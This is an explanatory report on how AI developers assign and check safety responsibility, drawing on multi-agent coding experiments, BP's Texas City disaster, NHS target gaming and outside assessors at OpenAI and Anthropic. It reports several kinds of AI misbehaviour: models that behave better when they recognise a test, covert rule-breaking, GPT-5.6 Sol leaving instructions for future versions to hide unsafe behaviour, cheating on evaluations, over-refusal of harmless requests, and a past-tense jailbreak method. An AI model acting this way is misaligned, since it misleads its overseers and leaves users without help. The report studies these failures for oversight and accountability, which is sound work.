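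In one version of the experiment, a single agent wrote the whole program. In the other, a manager agent read the task, divided it into eight modules and gave one to each of eight coding agents, which couldn't message each other. The researchers ran each version about 30 times with each of five Anthropic models. The safety score was the percentage of sepsis cases that the finished program caught.

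On this task, greater capability widened the gap between the team's score and the single agent's. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team scored about 59 points lower than the single agent. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, 5 with Opus 4.1, and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

Averaged over the five models, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team. To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had an AI model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, whether any noticed that it was missing sick patients, and whether any tried to fix it. When the researchers statistically controlled for these three behaviours, the gap fell to 4 points, so the behaviours accounted for 84% of it.

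That figure doesn't prove that testing and fixing raised the scores. The researchers randomly assigned each run to a single agent or a team, but they only observed which runs included testing and fixing. A manager that wrote poor instructions, for example, could have reduced both the testing and the score.

Srinivasan and colleagues call the whole pattern diffusion of responsibility, but much of it looks more like a failure to assign responsibility for how the modules worked together. The students on the intercom knew that someone was in trouble. In the agent teams, an agent noticed harm in only about 27% of runs, averaged across the models, because each coder had a module to finish and nobody had the job of trying the whole program.

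### Which fixes worked

The researchers tried several changes to the team. They added a group chat and had other agents (dedicated reviewers, fellow coders or the manager) review each coder's work, first for quality and then specifically for safety. They told every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system, which is close to Musk's position that safety at xAI is everyone's job. They also required coders to refer every safety concern to the manager. None of these changes reliably closed the gap, though the group chat helped with two models.

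Two other changes worked better. In one, a coder designated as safety lead had to make sure the finished program met the safety goal and could change any agent's files. In the other, the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system before dividing up the work. The table shows how many points each arrangement gained over the ordinary team.

| Model | Single agent | Group chat | Safety lead | Safety document | Lead and document |
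|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59.5 | 54.2 | 78.9 | 53.5 | 84.2 |
| Opus 4.7 | 35.7 | 15.9 | 23.1 | 15.8 | 29.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | 34.8 | −2.8 | 37.6 | 7.3 | 36.1 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 15.9 | 5.3 | 19.1 |
| Opus 4.1 | 4.7 | 6.3 | −0.6 | 10.5 | 10.9 |

The lead and the document seem to work in different ways. With a lead, the team tested more and noticed and fixed more problems. The document hardly changed any of that, but it apparently made each coder more cautious within its own module. That would explain why using both was the most dependable, though with Opus 4.7 it still fell short of the single agent.

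The top row also shows how badly the ordinary Mythos Preview team did. No score can exceed 100%, so a gain of 84.2 points means the ordinary team caught at most about 16% of cases on average, or four or five of the 28 patients. The team had built a program that was bad at finding sepsis, and usually nobody checked it. A preference for saving money over saving patients can't be the whole explanation, because a perfect program could have caught 14 patients within the cost limit.

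A program that catches more cases is safer, but it generally treats more people and costs more. When it had a lead and a document, the Mythos Preview team scored about 25 points higher than the single agent, and a hospital on a tight budget might find its program too cautious. The study uses the single agent's choice as a convenient standard of good behaviour, but that choice isn't necessarily correct.

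The results were weaker when the agents built a program to recommend 50 news articles. The team scored only 3 points lower than the single agent with Mythos Preview, and 12 to 17 points lower with the other models. Testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 16% of the gap, though that could be due to chance. On average, adding a safety lead alone raised the team's score by less than 2 points, and adding a lead with a document raised it by 8.5, while the single agent scored 12.4 points higher than the team. The goal was also flawed because it allowed at most 5% misinformation, but the test set contained only 45 genuine articles, so any full list of 50 had to include at least 10%.

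In the consulting tasks with Opus 4.1, an independent ethics lead with authority over the rest of the team was enough to raise the team's score above the single agent's.

All five models came from Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, and the goals in the software tasks were deliberately incompatible. Unlike human employees, the agents had no bonuses to lose or colleagues to offend, and they were trained to follow instructions closely, so a coding agent that ignored the rest of the program was partly doing as it was told. For a developer that uses teams of agents to write its software, the results are direct evidence about those tools. For Nair and her engineers they are only an analogy, but they support the kind of assignment she has, which combines a written limit with the power to act on it.

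### BP's Texas City refinery

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped from a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, reported on the disaster in 2007. A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, had reported two months earlier on safety at BP's five US refineries.

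On the day of the accident, nobody was responsible for several duties. The supervisor who knew the unit left that morning because of a family emergency, and nobody replaced him, although BP's procedures called for experienced supervision during a restart. All 15 people who died were contractors in or near temporary trailers close to the vent stack. They were there to do maintenance on a different unit, and nobody had warned them about the restart.

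The causes reached much higher in the company. BP ran its refineries as separate business units, much as it did when it set up its internal emissions market. The Baker panel found that the company gave refinery managers wide discretion without clearly defining what it expected of them on process safety (preventing fires, explosions and toxic leaks) or who was accountable for it. Delegation had worked well enough for emissions, where each unit had a number to meet and head office could add up the tonnes, but head office could not add up the chances of an explosion in the same way.

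After BP merged with Amoco, the previous owner of the Texas City refinery, head office told its refineries to cut their fixed costs by 25%. In 2004 it challenged them to cut another 25% the following year. The Chemical Safety Board concluded that cost-cutting, underinvestment and pressure to produce had weakened process safety at Texas City. A refinery manager therefore had a budget target with a figure and a date, but a much vaguer duty to prevent accidents. In effect, head office set the size of the cuts and left each refinery to work out what it could safely do without.

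BP measured safety mainly by counting injuries to individual workers. In 2004 the refinery had the lowest injury rate in its history, although accidents there killed three people that year. Both inquiries criticised BP for relying on this figure. Injury rates mostly reflect falls, cuts and burns, which have little to do with the condition of a tower or an alarm. If a refinery's chance of a major explosion doubled from 1 in 50 a year to 1 in 25, it would still have no explosion in 24 years out of 25, and the injury rate in those years would not reflect the added risk.

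An AI developer could make the same mistake with its rate of harmful answers. The post-training team might halve that rate in a year when the chance of a model breaking out of a test environment doubled, and the board would see only the improvement. The two dangers have different causes and different teams are responsible for them, so a company needs to measure them separately.

Investigators, like journalists, judge a disaster with hindsight. The Baker panel partly avoided this bias by finding similar weaknesses at BP refineries that hadn't exploded. It didn't inspect other companies' refineries, though, so it couldn't show that BP's decentralised structure was more dangerous than a centralised one. Refinery engineers also have decades of knowledge about what makes a tower overflow. AI developers know much less about how their systems fail, so they would find it harder to define each team's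 safety duties.

### Who answers for a test environment

When models from Anthropic, Google and Meta attacked outside systems during tests in 2026, the question of who was responsible involved more than one company. If a developer pays a contractor to build a test environment instead of building its own, each company can blame the other when something goes wrong.

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment that results when several organisations share the work on an AI system. An engineer quoted by Nguyen and colleagues compared it to Boeing blaming a supplier, and imagined an AI developer saying, "I am just using someone else's component." Ten of the 15 professionals McCormack and colleagues interviewed said they had to take other companies' compliance on faith. Some felt that even a site visit couldn't really settle whether to trust a supplier.

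Suppose the invented company hires a contractor to build a closed network where its new model can practise hacking. The contractor knows how the network works and which outside addresses a program inside it could reach, while the developer knows how capable the model is, whether its safeguards are off and when the test will start. A network that contained last year's model may not contain this year's, and the contractor may not know that the developer has switched models.

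The developer should therefore answer for the whole test, because it alone decides to run that model in that network on that day. The contractor can answer for something narrower, such as a signed list of every connection to the outside. Before each run, the person at the developer who confirms that the monitoring works should also use a harmless program to try those connections and some that aren't on the list. If the program gets out, that person should cancel the test.

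## How teams game their targets and who checks the figures

Teams inside an AI developer that report their own results are certifying their own work, much as a contractor does when it signs a list of a test network's connections. At the invented company, post-training reports how often its model fails the hostile test prompts, security reports how fast it fixes flaws, and both teams would like the figures to look good.

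Gaming means improving the measured figure without improving the result it stands for. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, describe it as "hitting the target and missing the point", and they include cases where people let unmeasured work get worse. Gaming can happen without lying. For example, some British councils met a quota for collecting waste paper although they had no means of recycling it, according to the National Audit Office, cited in *Take aim at NHS targets*.

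The economist Charles Goodhart gave the general reason, now called Goodhart's law, after watching the British government try to control inflation through targets for the money supply. He concluded that a statistical relationship tends to break down once somebody relies on it for control. Suppose the invented company has 1,000 hostile test prompts, and its model gives harmful answers to 5% of them and to 5% of similar requests from real users. The test is then a good guide. If the company turns the test result into a target, the post-training team may train the model on the 50 prompts it failed. The test figure could fall to 0.5% while the rate among real users falls only to 4%. The test would then no longer predict how often real users get harmful answers, even though nobody had falsified anything.

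### Targets in the English health service

The fullest evidence on gaming comes from English hospitals and ambulance services. From 2001 to 2005, the government published a rating of zero to three stars for each health-service organisation (a "trust"). Bevan and Hood (2006) call this "naming and shaming" in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* Managers of trusts that missed key targets risked losing their jobs.

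Reported performance improved quickly. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004, even though more people were coming. The slowest ambulance trusts had been reaching about 40% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and three years later the worst reached nearly 70%. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland are a useful comparison because they had no star ratings. In March 2003, 10% of patients on the waiting list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland had waited more than a year for planned hospital treatment, compared with almost nobody in England. The journalist Nicholas Timmins, whom the LSE quotes, had "no doubt" that the targets worked.

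Patient surveys suggest that the improvement was real but that the official figures overstated performance. In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients left within four hours, but only 77% of surveyed patients recalled doing so. Two years earlier the survey figure had been 69%. People misjudge how long they have waited, but there is no obvious reason why their recall would have changed enough to explain the eight-point rise.

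Bevan and Hood also found every common form of gaming. Ambulance trusts aimed to reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes, and their results clustered around 75% rather than well above it. Some allegedly met the target by moving depots from the countryside into towns, which left rural patients waiting longer.

Managers also hold back when they expect this year's result to set next year's target. BP's yearly emissions caps could have encouraged this. The economist Alec Nove wrote of Soviet factories that "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent", and researchers found the same pattern in English health-service cost targets in the 1990s. Giving every team the same fixed target removes the reason to hold back, but it gives teams more reason to stop once they reach the target. Basing each target on a team's own past results has the opposite effect,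 so a company has to choose between the two problems.

The worst harm came from neglecting work that nobody measured. One large hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years.

Other trusts changed what they counted. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their response times, and a graph of response times showed a suspicious spike at exactly eight minutes. Some trusts classed fewer than 10% of emergency calls as life-threatening, and others more than 50%. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until the emergency department could be sure of seeing them within four hours. To meet another target, which required hospitals to find emergency patients a bed within 12 hours, staff put trolleys in hallways and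 called them beds.

Finally, some trusts misreported their figures. Nine improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records, and five of these cases came to light only after pressure from outsiders. Auditors who made spot checks at 41 trusts found reporting errors at 19 but evidence of deliberate misreporting at only three. Across the studies that Bevan and Hood reviewed, between 7% and 33% of organisations gamed their figures. They feared this share would grow as honest managers saw that honest reporting put them at a disadvantage.

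### Injuries that workers don't report

Companies that count workplace injuries depend on injured people to report them. In 1999 Glenn Pransky and colleagues published a survey of American workers in manual jobs. Fewer than 5% had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year, but about 30% had lost time or needed lighter duties because of one. Fear of reprisals was among the reasons they gave for not reporting.

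Tahira Probst and colleagues found a similar gap in 2008 by comparing construction firms' official injury logs with medical insurance claims. The logs showed about 3 injuries per 100 workers and the claims about 11. Firms where workers thought management cared little about safety left out 81% of the injuries they should have recorded, and firms where workers thought management cared more still left out 47%.

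Bonuses for avoiding injuries could make underreporting worse. If 20 workers each receive $500 for a quarter without injuries, one who reports a sprained wrist costs her colleagues $9,500. But in 2012 the US Government Accountability Office found only two studies of how safety bonuses affect reporting, and neither found a link, although the experts it consulted thought that rewarding low injury counts could discourage reports. In an earlier survey by the office, more than a third of occupational health practitioners said they had been pressured to provide less treatment than a worker needed, in order to hide or play down the injury. American employers generally don't have to record an injury that needs only first aid, so treating a cut with a bandage instead of stitches can keep it out of the count.

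Priya Nair's annual review has the same flaw if it accepts her count of harmful answers without checking it. Her engineers will find some of those answers themselves, and each one they report brings her closer to a breach. The company should never reward a low number of reports. It can base her count on central safety's random samples and treat reports from her engineers as a credit to the team.

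### The same tactics at an AI developer

Some of these tactics already have close parallels in AI. Others are plausible but unconfirmed, because the evidence would be in internal records that outsiders never see.

| Form of gaming | What it would look like | Evidence at AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping at the threshold | Post-training reaches 0.5% on its test prompts and moves its engineers to other work | Plausible |
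| Holding back | A team finds a fix in October and saves it for January, when the new target starts | Plausible |
| Neglecting the unmeasured | The model refuses harmless questions or flatters users | Documented as a side effect; intent not shown |
| Choosing easy cases | A team tests short prompts in English, or tests many versions and publishes the best result | Documented for a popularity ranking, not for safety |
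| Reclassifying | A reviewer marks a serious incident as moderate | Plausible |
| Not reporting | Engineers fix a problem quietly and never log it | Plausible |

The easiest way to cut harmful answers is to refuse harmless requests along with harmful ones. Suppose the company's model gives 20 harmful answers in every 100,000 conversations, and 15 of them come from 1,000 conversations about chemistry and medicine. If the model refuses to discuss those subjects, the rate falls to 5 and the chief executive has kept her promise to the board, but 985 people with innocent questions get no help. The post-training team's target includes a limit of 2% on refusals of harmless requests. Those 985 refusals are only about 1% of all conversations, so an average over all conversations would miss the problem. The limit has to apply to each sensitive subject separately.

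In 2024 Justin Cui and colleagues tested more than 20 popular models and found that the ones that refused the most harmful requests also tended to refuse the most harmless ones. The rank correlation was almost 0.9, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. Careful training can produce the same pattern, so the result doesn't show that anyone was gaming a target. But a harm rate is of little use to a manager without the rate at which the model refuses harmless requests.

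Training towards a known test is harder to prove. A 2024 study by Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion showed how narrow a model's good behaviour can be. They took harmful requests that GPT-4o nearly always refused and put them in the past tense, asking how people used to do something. With up to 20 attempts per request, the share of requests it complied with rose from 1% to 88%. A team that tested only the original wording would have reported an excellent result, whether or not it had meant to choose easy prompts. Similarly, anecdotal evidence suggests that when a hospital publishes surgeons' death rates, some surgeons avoid high-risk patients, who often have the most to gain from an operation.

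The clearest documented case of developers choosing which results to report involves a popularity ranking. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots by users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the top scorer would be about 20 points above the average by luck alone. A safety team that runs a noisy test on many versions and reports only the best result gets an inflated score in the same way.

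No public evidence shows an AI developer marking down the severity of incidents to meet a target, but the incentive exists wherever a deadline depends on a severity rating. The security team at the invented company has seven days to fix a serious flaw and no deadline for a moderate one. Nair's count becomes a breach at 14, and a reviewer can bring 14 down to 13 by reclassifying one borderline answer. An auditor could look for a pattern like the ambulance spike, with many periods ending on 12 or 13 and hardly any on 14. There are only 13 four-week periods a year, so the auditor would need counts from several teams or several years to see it.

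### What safety benchmarks measure

A team can also meet a target honestly and deserve little credit, because some safety tests mostly measure how capable a model is. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues ran dozens of models through a range of ordinary capability tests and combined the results into a single capability score for each model, then checked how closely each safety benchmark correlated with that score.

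Scores on many safety tests closely tracked models' general capability. For TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the correlation was about 0.8, so capability accounted for roughly 64% of the variance in scores between models (0.8 squared). A company could therefore announce a "safety improvement" that it would have got just by building a larger model. On tests of dangerous knowledge, safety scores worsened as capability rose, because more capable models know more about weapons.

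Such a test is still useful despite the correlation, since users benefit from truthful answers whatever produced them. But the raw score is a poor basis for judging a safety team. If models of a certain capability usually score 80 and the team's model scores 82, the team can reasonably claim credit for only the 2 points.

In 2025 Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only about 16% used statistical tests to compare results, so many published improvements could be due to chance. The same year, Joe Needham and colleagues showed that leading models can often tell a test from real use, though less well than people can. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its results will overstate how well it behaves in real use, even if its developers did nothing to game the test.

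In a 2025 experiment, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a non-profit that studies whether models deceive their developers, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, which made it behave better, so part of the fall may not carry over to ordinary use. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that later joint work found models can increasingly favour what a grader prefers over what a user asked for as training progresses. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

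Cheating by a model can make a test result almost meaningless. When METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and counted the model's cheating. A team could choose the counting method that gives the more convenient result without lying, so the company should set the counting rule before anyone sees the result.

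One remedy is to make tests resemble real use. In June 2026 OpenAI described a method that replays earlier conversations, with private details protected, to an unreleased model. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) reports that OpenAI found this improved its estimates of how models would behave after launch and made the models less likely to notice they were being tested. However, past conversations can't include tricks that users haven't invented yet.

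### Meta's product risk reviews

Meta is the best public example of a company moving safety judgements from reviewers to product teams. It also works under unusually strict legal duties. In 2019 the company, then called Facebook, agreed to pay the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) $5 billion over privacy violations and to follow a 20-year order that took effect in 2020.

The order requires Meta to review the privacy risks of every new or changed product before launch and to record the review. Named compliance officers and the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, must certify to the FTC that Meta complies. An outside assessor examines the whole privacy programme every two years and must gather facts and run tests independently instead of relying mainly on management's assurances. The FTC can remove the assessor. In 2023 the FTC said that the assessor had found gaps in the programme, and it proposed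 stopping new launches until an assessor confirmed in writing that Meta complied. Meta called the proposal a political stunt.

In May 2025 NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk reviews. Product teams had previously needed approval from human reviewers before launching. Under the new process, a team fills in a questionnaire about its project and usually gets an instant decision that lists the risks and the conditions for launch. The team then verifies for itself that it has met those conditions. According to the documents, Meta was also considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

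Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that human experts would still assess new and complex problems. Meta's former director of responsible innovation, Zvika Krieger, told NPR that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that the company doesn't mainly judge them on privacy. He said earlier self-assessments had sometimes become box-ticking exercises that missed serious risks. In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk review organisation, saying the programme had matured and that more consistent automated checks could replace many individual reviews.

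The case for automation is reasonable because review queues grow quickly. An expert who is busy approving a new button colour has less time to review a feature aimed at teenagers. Automated rules also apply the same way to every team, while tired reviewers are sometimes inconsistent.

The questionnaire is the weak point because the decision can only be as good as the team's description of its own product. Suppose Meta handled 1,000 reviews a month, automated 900 of them, and teams left out something important in 2% of their answers. Eighteen flawed reviews a month would pass without an expert seeing them. An honest engineer who doesn't know that location data can identify a person will answer "no" to the question about personal data, and a team in a hurry has a reason not to check. Random checks of the automated decisions would show how common these omissions are. Meta could publish the error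 rate without revealing anything about its products, and that rate would be better evidence than the promise that only low-risk decisions are automated.

### What each check catches and costs

| Check | What it catches best | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate measurement team | Convenient counting | Specialists' salaries and slower results | It may report to someone who wants a good figure |
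| Hidden or rotating tests | Training towards the test | Writing new prompts; harder comparisons over time | Prompts leak |
| Paired targets | Harm moved from one measure to another | A second measurement and slower progress on the first | Something else stays unmeasured |
| Random audits | Reclassifying and failure to report | Reviewers' time | Small samples miss rare cases |
| Internal audit | Claims that the records don't support | Weeks of skilled work | Auditors are employees |
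| Outside assessors | Problems that senior managers would rather not see | Secure access, staff time and the risk of leaks | The company may set the terms |

OpenAI has advertised for someone outside its product teams to measure harm from its released products. According to OpenAI's *Product Manager, Safety Measurement*, the person hired will be responsible for the company's approach to this measurement, help decide what to measure, and represent the "topline safety metric". The salary is $293,000 to $385,000 plus shares, so even one such post is a noticeable cost for a small developer. The post is separate from the teams that sell the product, but it is in Safety Systems, the department that also builds safeguards and works on model training.

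A hidden test uses prompts that the team being judged has never seen, and the company can run it alongside the known test. If the post-training team's model fails 0.5% of the known prompts and 3% of equally hard hidden ones, the gap is a direct estimate of how much the known test understates the failure rate. A thousand new expert prompts each quarter, at an invented price of $20 each, would cost $80,000 a year. Bevan and Hood recommend a similar kind of uncertainty and compare it to speed cameras. Drivers may know where the cameras are, but not which ones are switched on or what exact speed triggers them. In a safety test, central safety would tell teams how it picks the prompts, but not which ones it has picked until afterwards.

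OpenAI and Anthropic also used a simpler version of this check in 2025, when they tested each other's models, as VentureBeat reported. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused up to 70% of questions in some tests for made-up facts. They therefore gave few false answers, while OpenAI's own models answered more questions and got more of them wrong. A target for false answers alone would have favoured Anthropic, and a target for helpfulness alone would have favoured OpenAI. Using both targets shows the trade-off, but a manager still has to decide how many refusals to accept to avoid one false answer.

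Random audits work best against reclassification. Suppose the security team marks 1,000 reports as minor in a quarter, and 50 of them were really serious. An auditor who rereads 60 chosen at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 50 (1 − 0.95^60). At half an hour each, this takes 30 hours. If only 10 of the 1,000 were serious, the same audit would have less than a 50% chance of finding any. If the team knows that audits will happen but not which reports the auditor will read, people should also be more careful with the other 940.

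Internal audit reviews the work of the people who check the figures. An auditor examining the post-training team's claim of a 0.4% failure rate would ask for the exact version of the model, the full list of prompts and the original answers. She would confirm that the team tested the version it released, look for dropped prompts, and have a specialist rerun a few hundred. She would also compare the dates of the tests with the launch calendar, because a completed checklist wouldn't show which came first. In 2024 employees claimed that OpenAI had sent out invitations to the launch party for GPT-4o before its safety team had run the tests, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*. OpenAI admitted that the schedule had been stressful but denied cutting corners.

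Most internal auditors know more about accounts than about language models, so they would need to borrow specialists from outside the team they are auditing. A harder problem is that senior managers may not want the truth either. In the Soviet Union, the officials who supervised factories had a stake in the same production figures as the factories, so they overlooked gaming or even encouraged it. Bevan and Hood saw a similar "audit hole" in England, where nobody systematically checked the data behind the star ratings. The chief executive who promised the board 5 harmful answers per 100,000 has the same kind of stake in the figures as the Soviet officials did. Internal auditors and anyone the company brings in from outside should therefore report to a board committee.

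### Outside assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm, or add evidence to, claims about the safety-critical capabilities and safeguards of its models. The attack on Hugging Face raised the question of what assessors might find inside OpenAI. On 12 September 2026, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

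OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* links the company's November agreements with four assessors to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement under which AI developers accept independent assessment of their safety controls, as ITPro noted.

| Assessor | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice; six people for four months | OpenAI chooses which employees they may interview |
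| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks from early December | It can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training, to find and correct unwanted behaviour | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

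Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has published the most detailed terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Under these terms, Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and approves each member of the team. Transluce may ask for more access, which OpenAI can refuse, and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information from the public report, but the full version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes there. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

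Apollo's terms are similar. OpenAI may withhold material because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal.

Critics objected mainly to the limits on whom the assessors can talk to and what they can read. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother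 Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI has the final say over much of the investigation and gives each assessor different terms. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.

OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and seek confirmation of what they learn informally.

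Tomek Korbak, formerly OpenAI's technical contact for two evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI had fired him and two other safety researchers, so he isn't a neutral witness. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI said the three had shared information improperly while working with outsiders on safety. The dismissals may make other employees hesitate to tell an assessor anything awkward, even with permission.

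Access to staff matters because the most useful evidence often comes from someone the company wouldn't have chosen to provide it. Bevan and Hood cite research on nursing homes in the US and Australia, where inspectors got a useful tip-off from staff on almost every visit. At OpenAI, the two employees who warned executives about poor monitoring did so in emails that an assessor would not have learned of by studying only models, test results and training records. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

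OpenAI has legitimate reasons to limit assessors' access in some ways. Its internal messages contain customers' data, legal advice and employees' private affairs, and a leak of model code could be dangerous. But it could let assessors pick interviewees at random from a staff list, and refuse a name only by giving a written reason that the assessor may publish. It could also let assessors search messages only in channels about testing and launches, which would cover most of what matters.

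More access won't help if assessors lack time to use it. The three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Narrow terms may also cause problems in the new programme. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 4 December 2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's pilot, and that researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding.

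### Outside reviews at Anthropic

Anthropic pledged embedded evaluators with employee-level access before OpenAI did. The best-documented outside checks on Anthropic so far, though, are METR's, which mostly involve reviewing the reasoning in Anthropic's own reports on the risks of its models.

In May 2026, METR reviewed the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too crude to reveal much about the overall risk. METR has since reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August report, according to its *Updates*.

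A published finding that the company's argument fell short is good evidence that a reviewer is independent, but OpenAI's new assessors haven't yet had the chance to publish one. A review that begins with the company's own report is better at finding weak arguments than missing facts. To find missing facts, METR has to look inside the company, and it has tested the systems that monitor AI agents at both Anthropic and OpenAI. METR (2026) said in March that it had written a 26-page report for Anthropic and given a redacted version to only some of its own staff. It published more detailed findings in May. At OpenAI, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks on a similar exercise and found several new weaknesses.

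The terms of outside evaluations can vary as much between projects as between companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR more private information and more editorial independence than in earlier evaluations. A few months later, METR needed approval from OpenAI's legal and communications staff to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Meta's privacy assessor is in a stronger position than any of these evaluators, because a regulator can remove the assessor and the order forbids the assessor from relying excessively on management's word. Yet even with that assessor, Meta could conduct most of its reviews by questionnaire.
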